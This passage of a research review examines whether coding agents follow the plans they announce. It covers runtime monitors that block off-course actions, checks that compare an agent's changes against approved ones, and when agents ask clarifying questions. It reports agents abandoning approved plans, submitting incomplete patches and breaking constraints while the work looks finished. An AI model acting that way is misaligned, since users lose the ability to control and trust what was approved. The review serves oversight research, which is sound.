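Planning alone contributed little of this gain. The agent solved 6.3 more issues with only the planner and 8.3 more with only the memory, so the two gained more together than the sum of their separate gains. The agent also repeated failed actions half as often and gave up or submitted an empty patch in 2.7% of runs instead of 8.3%. The baseline was mini-SWE-agent, the loop PMCoder uses, with the additions switched off. Liu and colleagues list mini-SWE-agent among the harnesses that already prescribe the standard workflow, so PMCoder probably improved on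 a generic plan rather than on no plan.

PMCoder also partly addresses the problem of bad reproduction tests. Before the run, a model writes a script from the issue text, and PMCoder uses the script only if it fails on the unmodified code. Only 185 of the 500 issues had a qualifying script. In a smaller set that Zhang and colleagues checked, the script passed at the end of 18 of 20 successful runs and 5 of 18 failed runs. A script can check for the reported symptom without checking everything the fix needs to do.

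The gain came almost entirely from easier issues. In the run that Zhang and colleagues broke down by difficulty, the baseline fixed none of the 45 issues that would take a person over an hour, and PMCoder fixed two. They conclude that PMCoder helps an agent avoid losing a fix it is already capable of making, but doesn't improve the model's reasoning. In single runs, PMCoder fixed 14 more issues than the baseline with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16 more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These gains, about 3 percentage points each, are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

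Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) followed up their plan experiments with *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, which describes LivePlan, a system that intervenes only when fixed rules detect a problem in SWE-agent's work. Such problems include patching before finding the bug, submitting an untested fix or repeating steps without progress. LivePlan blocks the most serious of these actions, then sends the agent a stock message or a suggestion for the next step from a stronger "advisor" model.

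The paper compared LivePlan with several alternatives, including SAGE, in which the advisor reads an earlier run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. The table gives the percentage of Python issues from SWE-bench Pro that each model fixed.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan only | 21.8 | 13.2 | 52.5 |
| New plan from the advisor (SAGE) | 18.8 | 18.2 | 50.4 |
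| Stock messages when the agent goes off course | 25.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 |
| Advisor consulted every five steps | 28.8 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
| LivePlan | 34.1 | 28.4 | 58.0 |

Much of LivePlan's gain comes from the stronger model's advice, since stock messages alone added only 1.7 to 5.8 points. Timing seems to matter too, because the same advisor helped less when it gave advice at fixed intervals. In one run, the agent had just found the bug when the five-step check took place. The advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it and sent it back to search.

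SAGE shows the risk of a detailed but wrong plan. For one issue that the agent had originally fixed, the advisor's plan directed it to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch. The standard workflow can't fail this way because it names no files.

### Plans written for one issue

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran the clearest test of plans written for specific issues. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code to write every fix and changed only which model wrote the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 42.8% of issues without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 49.2% with a plan from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model. It fixed between 54.2% and 56.0% with plans from Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

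A gain of 15 points is large compared with the usual variation between runs. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute it solely to the quality of the plan, but the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing anything, while the smaller model had 100 turns to carry out the fix. A plan written after that much investigation may already contain the diagnosis, which is often the hardest part of fixing a bug. The experiment shows that a weaker model benefits when a stronger one investigates first, but not how much a strong model would gain from a plan for work it could do alone.

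Sonnet's plans did 1.8 to 3.6 points better than those of the more capable Opus. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may require more reasoning than the smaller model can do, while Sonnet's spell out the steps. The difference could also be due to chance.

They also trained the smaller model on 576 successful runs from another model. When trained on only the planning part of those runs, the smaller model fixed 53.8% of issues without a written plan and 53.2% with one. Training apparently replaced most of the benefit of writing a plan, although seeing successful work on similar issues may also have helped. This is consistent with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small doing only slightly worse without the standard workflow.

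For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) wrote reference plans for 163 real bug fixes and features. They tested each step by checking that an agent could produce an equivalent change from it. The finished plans averaged about two steps and two or three file locations, but nearly 12 constraints. One plan required the agent to stop a program from trimming spaces when it imported tab-separated files, without changing how it handled comma-separated files. The steps of the caching plan are also easy to list, but its constraints, such as keeping account pages out of the cache, are more likely to determine whether it is right.

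### Stronger models

The models in these experiments are much weaker than current ones. PMCoder fixed two of the 45 hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36 to 38 of them in each of three ordinary harnesses, and 93% to 95% of 391 easier issues. Planning can't add much to a score that high, so this benchmark can no longer show whether it helps the best models.

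Two experiments used stronger models on other tasks. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the closer of the two to the standard-plan tests, compared GPT-5.4's performance on 80 command-line tasks with and without instructions to research, plan, implement and verify. At low reasoning effort, accuracy was the same with the instructions, but cost was 56% higher. At medium effort, the agent solved eight tasks with the instructions that it had failed without them, and failed four that it had solved, at 6% higher cost. At high effort, it gained five tasks and lost two, at 7% lower cost. If gains and losses were equally likely, splits at least as uneven as these would occur about 39% and 45% of the time, respectively, so the workflow may have had no effect on accuracy.

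In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own code to meet a series of new requirements, 196 stages in all. When the prompt required a written plan before any code, the share of stages at which the code passed every test fell from 11.2% to 8.2% for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 10.7% to 9.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 14.8% to 8.2% for GPT-5.5. The largest fall is only 13 stages, and because tests carry over from stage to stage, one early mistake can cause failures at several later stages.

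The planned code was better in other respects. It passed the tests of the main functions slightly more often, contained less redundant code and concentrated less of its complexity in a few large functions. GPT-5.5's score for this concentration fell from 0.49 to 0.29. The planned code still got worse as the requirements accumulated, but it started out better. A benchmark that checks only whether a single fix passes its tests wouldn't measure this benefit, which may matter more to a team than a few points of accuracy.

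None of these experiments gives a strong model a plan that someone else wrote for the task, so current models have no result comparable to the 15-point gain in *DCAS*. No person reads, corrects or rejects a plan in any of them either, so they provide evidence about *p*, the chance that the agent goes wrong, but not about *r*, the chance that a reader notices. Their tasks also come with tests that define success, unlike the request for a cache.

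In *Waypoint* (2026), human participants each shaped two plans, one in an agent's built-in planning mode and one in a tool also called Waypoint. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help, and another 16 runs had no plan. The study also traces each participant's requests from the accepted plan to the changed files, the agent's actions and the test results. With only two programming tasks, it is too small to detect a modest change in success, but the tracing can show whether a person's correction to the plan reached the code.

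## Experiments on whether agents carry out the plans they announce

Correcting the caching plan helps only if the agent then follows the corrected version. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested only partly followed the standard workflow, but that workflow came from the harness's developers. In plan mode the agent writes the plan itself, so it might be more likely to follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their own plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They use the term "declaration-execution gap" for the mismatch between the plan an agent announces and what it then does.

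### Plans in the context and plans in the control flow

Oota and colleagues gave agents the same tasks under three conditions:

- No plan. The agent runs an ordinary ReAct loop.
- Plan in context. The model picks a type of plan and writes one, and the same loop then runs with the plan in its context. Nothing in the loop depends on the plan.
- Plan in the control flow. The model picks a type of plan, and the harness starts a program built for that type. The program decides which step the agent works on next.

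An approved plan in Claude Code works mostly like a plan in context.

The model could pick from four types, which Oota and colleagues call planning patterns. For the cache, they might look like this:

- Predefined. The agent writes a complete list (find the product queries, add the Redis client, wrap the three endpoints, clear entries when a product changes) and works through it. If the Redis library won't install, the rest of the list stays as it is.
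- Sequential. The agent does one step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps. After the failed installation, it can add a step to find a compatible version.
- Hierarchical. An orchestrator splits the job into subgoals, such as "store product responses" and "clear them when a product changes". It splits these again until each piece is a single tool call, which it gives to a worker.
- Search. The agent writes up to four competing plans, for example one with Redis, one with in-process memory and one with cache headers. It tries each on a fresh copy of the code, and a model then picks the best attempt using a checklist it wrote beforehand.

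The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, two sets of web-browsing tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Most results are averages of three runs. An agent could take at most 24 steps in its environment, and on SWE-bench it couldn't run any tests.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

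The table gives the percentage of issues each model fixed. The middle rows show the four patterns built into the control flow, each applied to every issue.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 38.4 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Plan in context | 36.0 | 22.3 | 12.6 |
| Predefined | 37.2 | 30.3 | 24.7 |
| Sequential | 39.5 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Hierarchical | 44.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
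| Search | 40.0 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Pattern chosen by the model | 41.5 | 31.3 | 25.7 |

Putting a plan in the context had no consistent effect. Across the three models and four benchmarks, it raised success in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six. The largest gain was 4.4 points and the largest loss 2.4, both on SWE-bench.

All three models did best with the hierarchical pattern, scoring 8 to 16 points higher than with a plan in context. But the predefined pattern better fits a user who wants the agent to carry out an approved plan unchanged. DeepSeek-V4, the strongest of the three on this benchmark, fixed slightly fewer issues with the predefined pattern than with no plan, while the two weaker models gained about 12 points.

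Even when a plan is built into the control flow, the agent may not follow it. Oota and colleagues instruct most of the workers to treat a step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and to ignore it if the fix needs something else. The program controls which step a worker receives, but the worker decides what to do with it. In one full set of runs on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed about two. Qwen3.6 completed an average of 2.4 steps out of 9.4. Neither model finished its whole plan in more than 0.5% of runs.

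So the success of the best pattern on SWE-bench can't depend on agents carrying out their plans in full. The 24-step limit explains part of the shortfall, since a 13-step plan leaves fewer than two actions for each step. The gain may come from dividing up the search for the bug, or from more computation, because the hierarchical pattern generally calls the model more often and generates more text. Oota and colleagues tested one form of extra computation by running the agent three times without a plan and having a model pick the best attempt. This fixed 41.0% of issues with DeepSeek-V4 and 30.4% with Qwen3.6. For Qwen3.6, that is most of the improvement from 17.9% with no plan to 33.0% with the hierarchical pattern.

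The same control matters even more for the search pattern, which made between three and four attempts per issue on average. On SWE-bench, three unplanned attempts did slightly better than search with both models, but on ALFWorld they did much worse. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 91.8% of ALFWorld's household tasks with search, 52.6% with three unplanned attempts and 48.0% with a plan in context. Starting over with a different plan evidently helps in a game in which the agent doesn't know where anything is.

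#### Choosing a pattern for each task

Retries account for nearly all of the apparent gain from matching the kind of plan to the task. With the right pattern picked for every issue in hindsight, DeepSeek-V4 would fix 55.2%, 11 points more than with the hierarchical pattern alone. But picking the best of four results also gives the agent four chances at each issue. When Oota and colleagues ran the hierarchical pattern three times and counted an issue as fixed if any attempt worked, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 53.8%. Qwen3.6 fixed 44.9% this way, compared with 44.5% for the hindsight choice.

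There was no evidence that the models chose patterns to suit particular issues. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 41.5% of issues with its own choices, and randomly shuffling those choices among the issues would have given about 40.6%, a difference well within chance. When writing plans for the ordinary loop, it picked the hierarchical type for roughly 3% of issues, though that pattern worked best. More reasoning before the choice didn't help. Oota and colleagues write that the models' choices did worse than the best single pattern on every benchmark, but in their results Gemma's choices did better on WebArena, with 43.2% against 37.8%.

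### How often agents kept to their plans

To measure the gap, Oota and colleagues wrote a program that compares the plan in an agent's context with the actions the agent took. The program drops any text that doesn't describe an action and tries to match each remaining step to an action, in the announced order. Extra actions don't count against the agent, but the whole run fails the check if any step is missing. In one ALFWorld run, for example, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. It went to two countertops before it picked up a mug, which still matches the plan.

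The next table shows the percentage of SWE-bench runs that kept the plan's structure by this standard.

| Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

A five-step plan for the cache would be in the group that agents kept intact in 13% to 26% of runs. The groups with the longest plans are small, and DeepSeek-V4's rate, 21.2%, varied widely between sets of runs.

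The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. The text describes WebArena as an easy case, where plans averaged under four steps and agents kept 66% to 69% of them. But the detailed results for WebArena show plans of five to seven steps, of which agents kept 42% to 68%. Going by the detailed results, the range over all four benchmarks is 12% to 68%.

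Compounding explains some of the fall with plan length, as in the argument about 20 decisions. If an agent has an independent chance *q* of carrying out each step, it keeps a plan of *n* steps intact with probability *q^n*. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 kept 25.6% of its four-to-five-step plans, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.74. At that *q*, it would keep about 14% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the 15.5% that Oota and colleagues found. On ALFWorld, the fall was steeper than compounding alone would produce. Gemma kept 49.6% of its four-to-five-step plans, so compounding would leave about 36% of plans with six or seven steps intact, but it kept only 4.8%.

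The measure itself is shaky. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed with each other on 71% of them. Because they could have agreed on about 55% by chance, Oota and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

*κ* = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*),

where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. For the two people *κ* was 0.35. For the program it was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. The program is therefore about as reliable as a person at this job, but people aren't reliable at it either. Whether an agent that greps for a function name has "located the cause of the error" is a matter of opinion. The human check also covered only ALFWorld, and the matching rules differ by benchmark, so the SWE-bench percentages are best read as rough.

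An agent may have a good reason to break its plan. It may have skipped a step because it already had the answer, or dropped one that turned out to be wrong. The program counts harmless and harmful omissions as the same failure. If the caching agent leaves out "check how the endpoints are registered", it does no harm, but if it leaves out "clear the entry when a product changes", customers see old prices.

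### Plans that look good and runs that succeed

The most important result for people who approve plans is how well a plan's apparent quality predicts success. Oota and colleagues had a language model score each plan from 0 to 3 on whether it covered the goal, chose suitable tools and put clear steps in a sensible order. They gave the model the goal, the available tools and the plan, but not what happened afterwards, which is close to the information a user has on the approval screen.

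On ALFWorld, the plans' scores barely correlated with success. Oota and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each model, each kind of plan and each of two sets of runs, and got values between −0.06 and 0.181. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in success (0.181² ≈ 0.033). DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the tasks with its plans in context, which averaged 2.84 out of 3, but 91% with its search plans, which averaged 2.53.

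The content of a plan may still matter. When most plans score close to 3, the scores vary too little to predict much. ALFWorld also hides the location of objects until the agent looks, so a sensible plan to fetch a mug can fail because the mug is in a drawer. A coding agent, by contrast, can read the project before it plans. In the *DCAS* experiments, plans from a stronger model raised a weaker model's success on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, so the content of a coding plan can affect whether the agent succeeds.

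The scores are also noisy. Oota and colleagues took their scoring scheme from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses separate language-model judges for different aspects of an agent's work. The judge of plan quality was the least consistent, with an agreement of 0.63 between repeated scores of the same runs, where 1 is perfect. With a hand-written prompt, it found only 52% of the planning errors that people had marked, and with an automatically tuned prompt it found 76%. If the judge in the ALFWorld experiment was about as inconsistent, correcting for that would raise the highest correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.23.

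An agent can fix a bug without being able to complete its plan, as one of the SWE-bench plans that Oota and colleagues reproduce shows. The bug made Django, a Python web framework, ignore all but one of several filters on the same relation. The agent's hierarchical plan begins with writing a small test and running it to confirm the bug, and ends with running the full test suite. The agent couldn't run tests in this experiment, so it couldn't have completed either step. The hierarchical pattern still fixed the bug in both of two runs, which none of the other three patterns did. A careful reviewer would have approved this plan, partly because of its tests, unless they knew the agent couldn't run them, in which case they would have rejected it.

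Similarly, the neat list of steps in the caching plan is weak evidence that the cache will work and an unreliable description of what the agent will do. But the user approving the plan can judge whether its decisions match what they want. A general judge of plan quality can't know that shop assistants read prices out to customers, or that nobody on the team wants to run another service. It therefore makes sense for the user to focus on Redis, the 60 seconds and the list of endpoints, and to give little weight to how tidy the steps look.

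### Where the plan loses its influence

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the model for signs that it was still using its plan. They replayed recorded ALFWorld runs twice each, once with the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan and once without it. They then compared the model's internal states (long lists of numbers) just before each action in the two replays. Their measure was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the states, which is 0 if the plan makes no difference.

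With Llama-3.1-70B, the difference averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop. Mehta and Datta also examined 31 runs that a model classified as departing from the agent's plan. In these runs, the difference fell below 0.05 an average of about four steps before the first departure.

The difference between the two states can drop even while the agent is still following the plan, because the agent repeats parts of the plan in its own notes as it works, and the replay without the plan still contains those notes. For Qwen3-32B, the difference instead grew as the run went on.

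A harness that runs out of context space has to delete or summarise older messages. In a rougher test by the same researchers, the agent completed 56.7% of tasks with its full history, 22.0% when the harness kept only the instructions and the latest four messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the plan. Keeping the plan therefore didn't make up for losing what the agent had learned since writing it. A long caching job would need a record of which endpoints the agent has finished and what went wrong with the Redis library, as well as the plan.

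Newer models can follow a plan very closely, at least at the start. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested agents on customer-service tasks using pairs of plans that differed only in the phrase that set which of two records to look up first. On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up record A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. Without a plan, it looked up A first in 85% of runs.

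The last figure shows the trap that the title refers to. Removing the A-first plan changed the result by only six points because the plan happened to agree with what the model would have done anyway. Someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model hardly reads its plan. An agent's own plan will often match its habits in the same way, so watching it follow an unedited plan reveals little about whether it would follow an edited one. The switch from 91% to 0.3% suggests that it would, if the edit concerns something it is about to do. A single sentence giving the priority worked almost as well as a whole plan.

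Li and colleagues measured only the first relevant lookup, and the plan stayed in view throughout, so their results are compatible with those of Oota and colleagues, whose agents had to follow several steps in a row. Following the plan also had little effect on task completion. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 80.0% of a smaller set of retail tasks without a plan, and 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans. Across three models and two kinds of customer service, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero. Large changes would have been surprising, since the agent could safely look up either record first. On airline tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 50% more tokens with a plan but was not measurably more successful.

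These are also the strongest models in this group of experiments. DeepSeek-V4's best result on SWE-bench Verified, 44.2%, is far below what Claude Opus 5.5 achieves in an ordinary harness. A stronger model might follow its plan more closely because it makes fewer mistakes, or depart from it more often because it detects more errors in the plan. Nobody has rerun Oota and colleagues' comparison using a stronger model.

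### Keeping the work in line with the plan

The most direct remedy is to give the agent one step at a time. On SWE-bench, an agent working this way, in the sequential pattern, fixed 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points more issues than one with a plan in context. It completed every step of its sequential plans, but this was easier because it could rewrite the remaining steps as it went.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a stricter version. The agent sees only the remaining steps and the conditions for taking them, and the list shrinks as results come in. Separate software checks each tool call against formal rules and blocks any call that would break one. It also checks the result, and stops the run if the tool didn't behave as described. This can enforce a rule such as "make no edits to the account endpoints" if someone writes it in a form that software can check, which for a rule like "keep prices fresh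 enough for the shop" would mean choosing a number first.

After blocking five actions in a row, LivePlan, the monitoring system from Liu and colleagues, lets the next one through so that the run doesn't stall. On SWE-bench Verified, 40% of runs without LivePlan contained a skipped phase or a repeated loop, compared with 14% of runs with it. The success rate rose from 38.2% to 49.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 74.2% to 79.2% with MiniMax-M2.5.

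In nearly all the cases where LivePlan lost a fix that the agent had previously found, the advisor model gave correct advice that the agent failed to carry out. In one case, the advisor identified all five parts of the correct change, but the agent made only some of them, later decided against one, and submitted an incomplete patch. LivePlan's rules cover only the general workflow of finding, fixing and testing, so an agent could replace Redis with in-process memory, test the result and submit it without breaking any of them.

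A harness can catch that kind of swap by checking what changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) introduces EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an operation made with the changes a person approved, and lets the work continue only if they match. On 12 business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected every mismatch in 39 combinations of task and fault. But each of those tasks had an exact approved outcome, which a plan in prose doesn't provide. For the caching job, a simpler report would still be useful. The harness could list the files the agent changed and the libraries it added, which would show the user that the agent edited seven files when the plan named five, or that it never added the Redis client. The agent could add its reasons, but the list shouldn't depend on the agent noticing that it had departed from the plan.

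A report at the end comes too late for some changes, so the agent may also need to ask again partway through. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now exceeds the agent's limit. Similarly, a user who approved a 60-second expiry on the understanding that prices change once a day would want to know if the agent finds a script that changes them every ten seconds.

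Asking after every change would bring back the stream of prompts that plan approval is supposed to replace. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a new subgoal may change the agent's method but not give the agent new powers. An agent with permission to read the code, edit a test and run it in a sandbox can try a different way of debugging, but it can't decide that the fix requires deploying code or changing credentials.

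This rule works well for safety but poorly for design, since it would let the agent move the cache from Redis into each server's memory. To prevent this, the plan could mark the few decisions that need new approval if they change, such as the choice of Redis, the maximum age of a price and the exclusion of account pages. The agent could then reorder its steps, add files or rewrite a test without asking. The evidence on long plans also supports keeping this list short, since an agent is more likely to follow three conditions than thirteen steps.

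## Experiments with incomplete requests: when asking helps

An agent can carry out every step of its plan and still build the wrong cache if the request left out how old a cached price may be. The experiments described so far used complete tasks, so they can't show what happens when an agent has to get a missing fact from the user. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by removing information from a task and letting the agent ask for it.

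### The basic experiment

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, set the pattern. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail. Then they ran agents in three settings:

- Full. The agent gets the original issue and can't ask anything.
- Hidden. The agent gets the summary and can't ask anything.
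- Interaction. The agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user. This is another copy of GPT-4o, which has the original issue and says it doesn't have the information if the issue doesn't contain the answer.

In all three settings, success means passing the project's tests. The drop from Full to Hidden measures how much the missing detail reduces success, and the rise from Hidden to Interaction measures how much the agent recovers by asking questions.

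All six models did better when they asked, but none did as well as with the original issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate the value of the questions, because an agent can fix some issues without asking anything. A better measure is the share of the gap that the questions close:

(success with questions − success without) / (success with the complete task − success without).

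Two later papers report all three numbers. In *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), one model asks questions about a shortened issue and another, Seed OSS 36B, fixes it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent interviews a simulated client and then builds the software alone.

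| Agent | No questions | With questions | Complete task | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed OSS 36B, questions from GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna on freelance jobs | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash on freelance jobs | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

The gains on the freelance jobs are very large, probably in part because the tests depend on details that nobody could guess, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. Even with complete requirements, these two agents failed 25% and 29% of the jobs, so missing information was only one of their problems.

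### A missing goal, a missing detail and a missing rule

Agents fail in different ways depending on which part of a request is unclear or missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 office and computing tasks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Three of the tasks illustrate the method.

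| What changes | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in a file and submit the number | Pick a suitable summary of the file | The file's location, with no word on what to produce |
| Context | Build a sales report from the authoritative source and submit it in a given format | Work out the right context from the available sources | Build the report, with no guidance on which source counts or how to submit it |
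| Constraint | Find three meeting slots without opening protected profiles | Avoid clearly secret material, but decide whether a "readiness profile" is needed | Use any readiness material that seems useful |

For the caching task, the equivalents would be naming the product endpoints without asking for a cache, leaving out that two servers share the load, and leaving out the rule against caching account pages.

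Huang, Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if it is both completed and compliant. It is completed if the agent produces the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent breaks none of the rules in the complete version, including rules it never saw.

| Version | Completed | Compliant | Success | Estimated success with answers |
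|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually didn't finish when the goal was unclear. When the context was unclear, they also searched more, using an average of 181,000 tokens on the ambiguous version of the task, compared with 107,000 on the complete one. When the constraint was missing, they finished as often as usual but violated it almost every time. A missing constraint is the most dangerous gap for someone who leaves an agent to work alone, because the result looks finished.

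The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than the result for the ambiguous version, where some warning remained and agents still broke a rule in more than half of the runs. In the meeting task, the rewritten request encouraged the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the new tool descriptions no longer identified that material as private, so a careful person could have broken the hidden rule too.

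Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column is an estimate. If an agent asked at least one question in a run, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. With *C* equal to 1 for a run that contains a question and 0 otherwise, *J* the observed success and *F* the average on the complete task, the estimate for each run is

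(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*.

This is generous because it assumes that any question brings out all the missing information. Even so, success with a missing constraint rises only to 3.2%. No run succeeded without the constraint, so agents probably asked in only about 4% of those runs, assuming the ones that asked would have had a typical success rate on the complete task. An agent with no goal has an obvious reason to ask, while one that lacks only a constraint can carry on without asking.

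### Noticing that something is missing

To benefit from asking, an agent has to notice a gap in the request, judge whether it matters, and ask a question whose answer it can use. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested the first ability by randomly giving agents either the original issue or the summary and letting them ask questions. A good agent would ask only about the summaries. Without explicit encouragement, the models almost never asked. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary questions for 8% of the originals. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%.

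The same encouragement didn't work on other models. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts. With the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on about 94% of the summaries but also on about 93% of the originals, which a user would find exhausting. Both models chose correctly whether to ask about half the time, no better than guessing.

These are old models, and the summaries were easy to recognise as incomplete because they were short and were missing the code and error messages. A request like "Add caching to the API" is harder to recognise because it reads as if it were complete.

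The harness also affects how often an agent asks. *AM-Bench* tested the same five models in four harnesses. When requests were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in each of the other three. One of those three, Codex, ran in its non-interactive mode, in which an agent has little reason to expect a reply. Comparisons of how readily models ask should therefore use the same harness for every model.

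Vague terms in a request cause errors, as missing facts do. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three incomplete versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one without the goal, one without some technical requirements, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems with the clarified instructions and 9% with the incomplete ones. It did worst with vague terms, at 6.7%. The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary work, since hardly anyone could write a function without a description of its purpose. But the result for vague terms is a useful warning, because a request with a term such as "fast" or "clean up" doesn't look incomplete.

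### Judging whether the gap matters

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig sorted the information missing from 112 vague SWE-bench issues into six categories to find out which kinds affect success. They then made three versions of each of the 500 Verified issues, with different categories removed, and ran the agent on 700 of these versions without letting it ask questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the complete issues.

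Most versions lacked more than one kind of information, so the researchers used Shapley values to divide the credit for success among the categories. They trained a model to predict success from the categories present, then averaged how much each category changed the prediction over every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 20% with neither an error message nor a description of the expected behaviour, 35% with only the error message, 25% with only the description, and 45% with both. The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17.5. The description adds 5 or 10, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the 25 points gained by including both.

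Scaled to add up to 1, the weights in the experiment were:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | 0.184 |
| Version or environment | 0.163 |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 |
| External references | 0.065 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative. It also comes from bug-fixing tasks, where an error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty file. A request for a new cache has no error message, and expected behaviour, such as how old a cached price may be, probably matters much more.

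The researchers also argue that users most often leave out information that matters less, but their paper reports the figures inconsistently. Its table of categories lists error information as missing from 65% of the vague issues and expected behaviour as missing from 33%, while the discussion swaps the two figures. If the table is right, users most often leave out the information that would help the agent most.

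*CONTRA* (2026) introduces a more direct way to judge a single question. The method writes programs for the different answers a user might give, runs them, and checks whether they behave differently. A program that keeps prices for 60 seconds and one that keeps them for five seconds would sometimes return different prices, so the question about expiry would pass the test. A question about what to name an internal function would fail because the name doesn't change the program's behavior. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, the method balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones better than competing methods did. Agents that decided for themselves often missed necessary questions, while an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asked many unnecessary ones. The test is still only a rough guide to the value of information because it doesn't measure how much a difference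 matters to the user. For example, changing the wording of a log message also changes what a program does.

### Asking a question whose answer can be used

A question can address the right gap and still fail because the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, a question counts as answerable if the short issue lacks the information and the original contains it. Answerable questions tended to request something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error trace, giving a version number or running a command. Unanswerable ones tended to be about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run. For the cache, a shop manager can say how old a displayed price may be, but probably not which entries Redis should discard when it runs out of memory.

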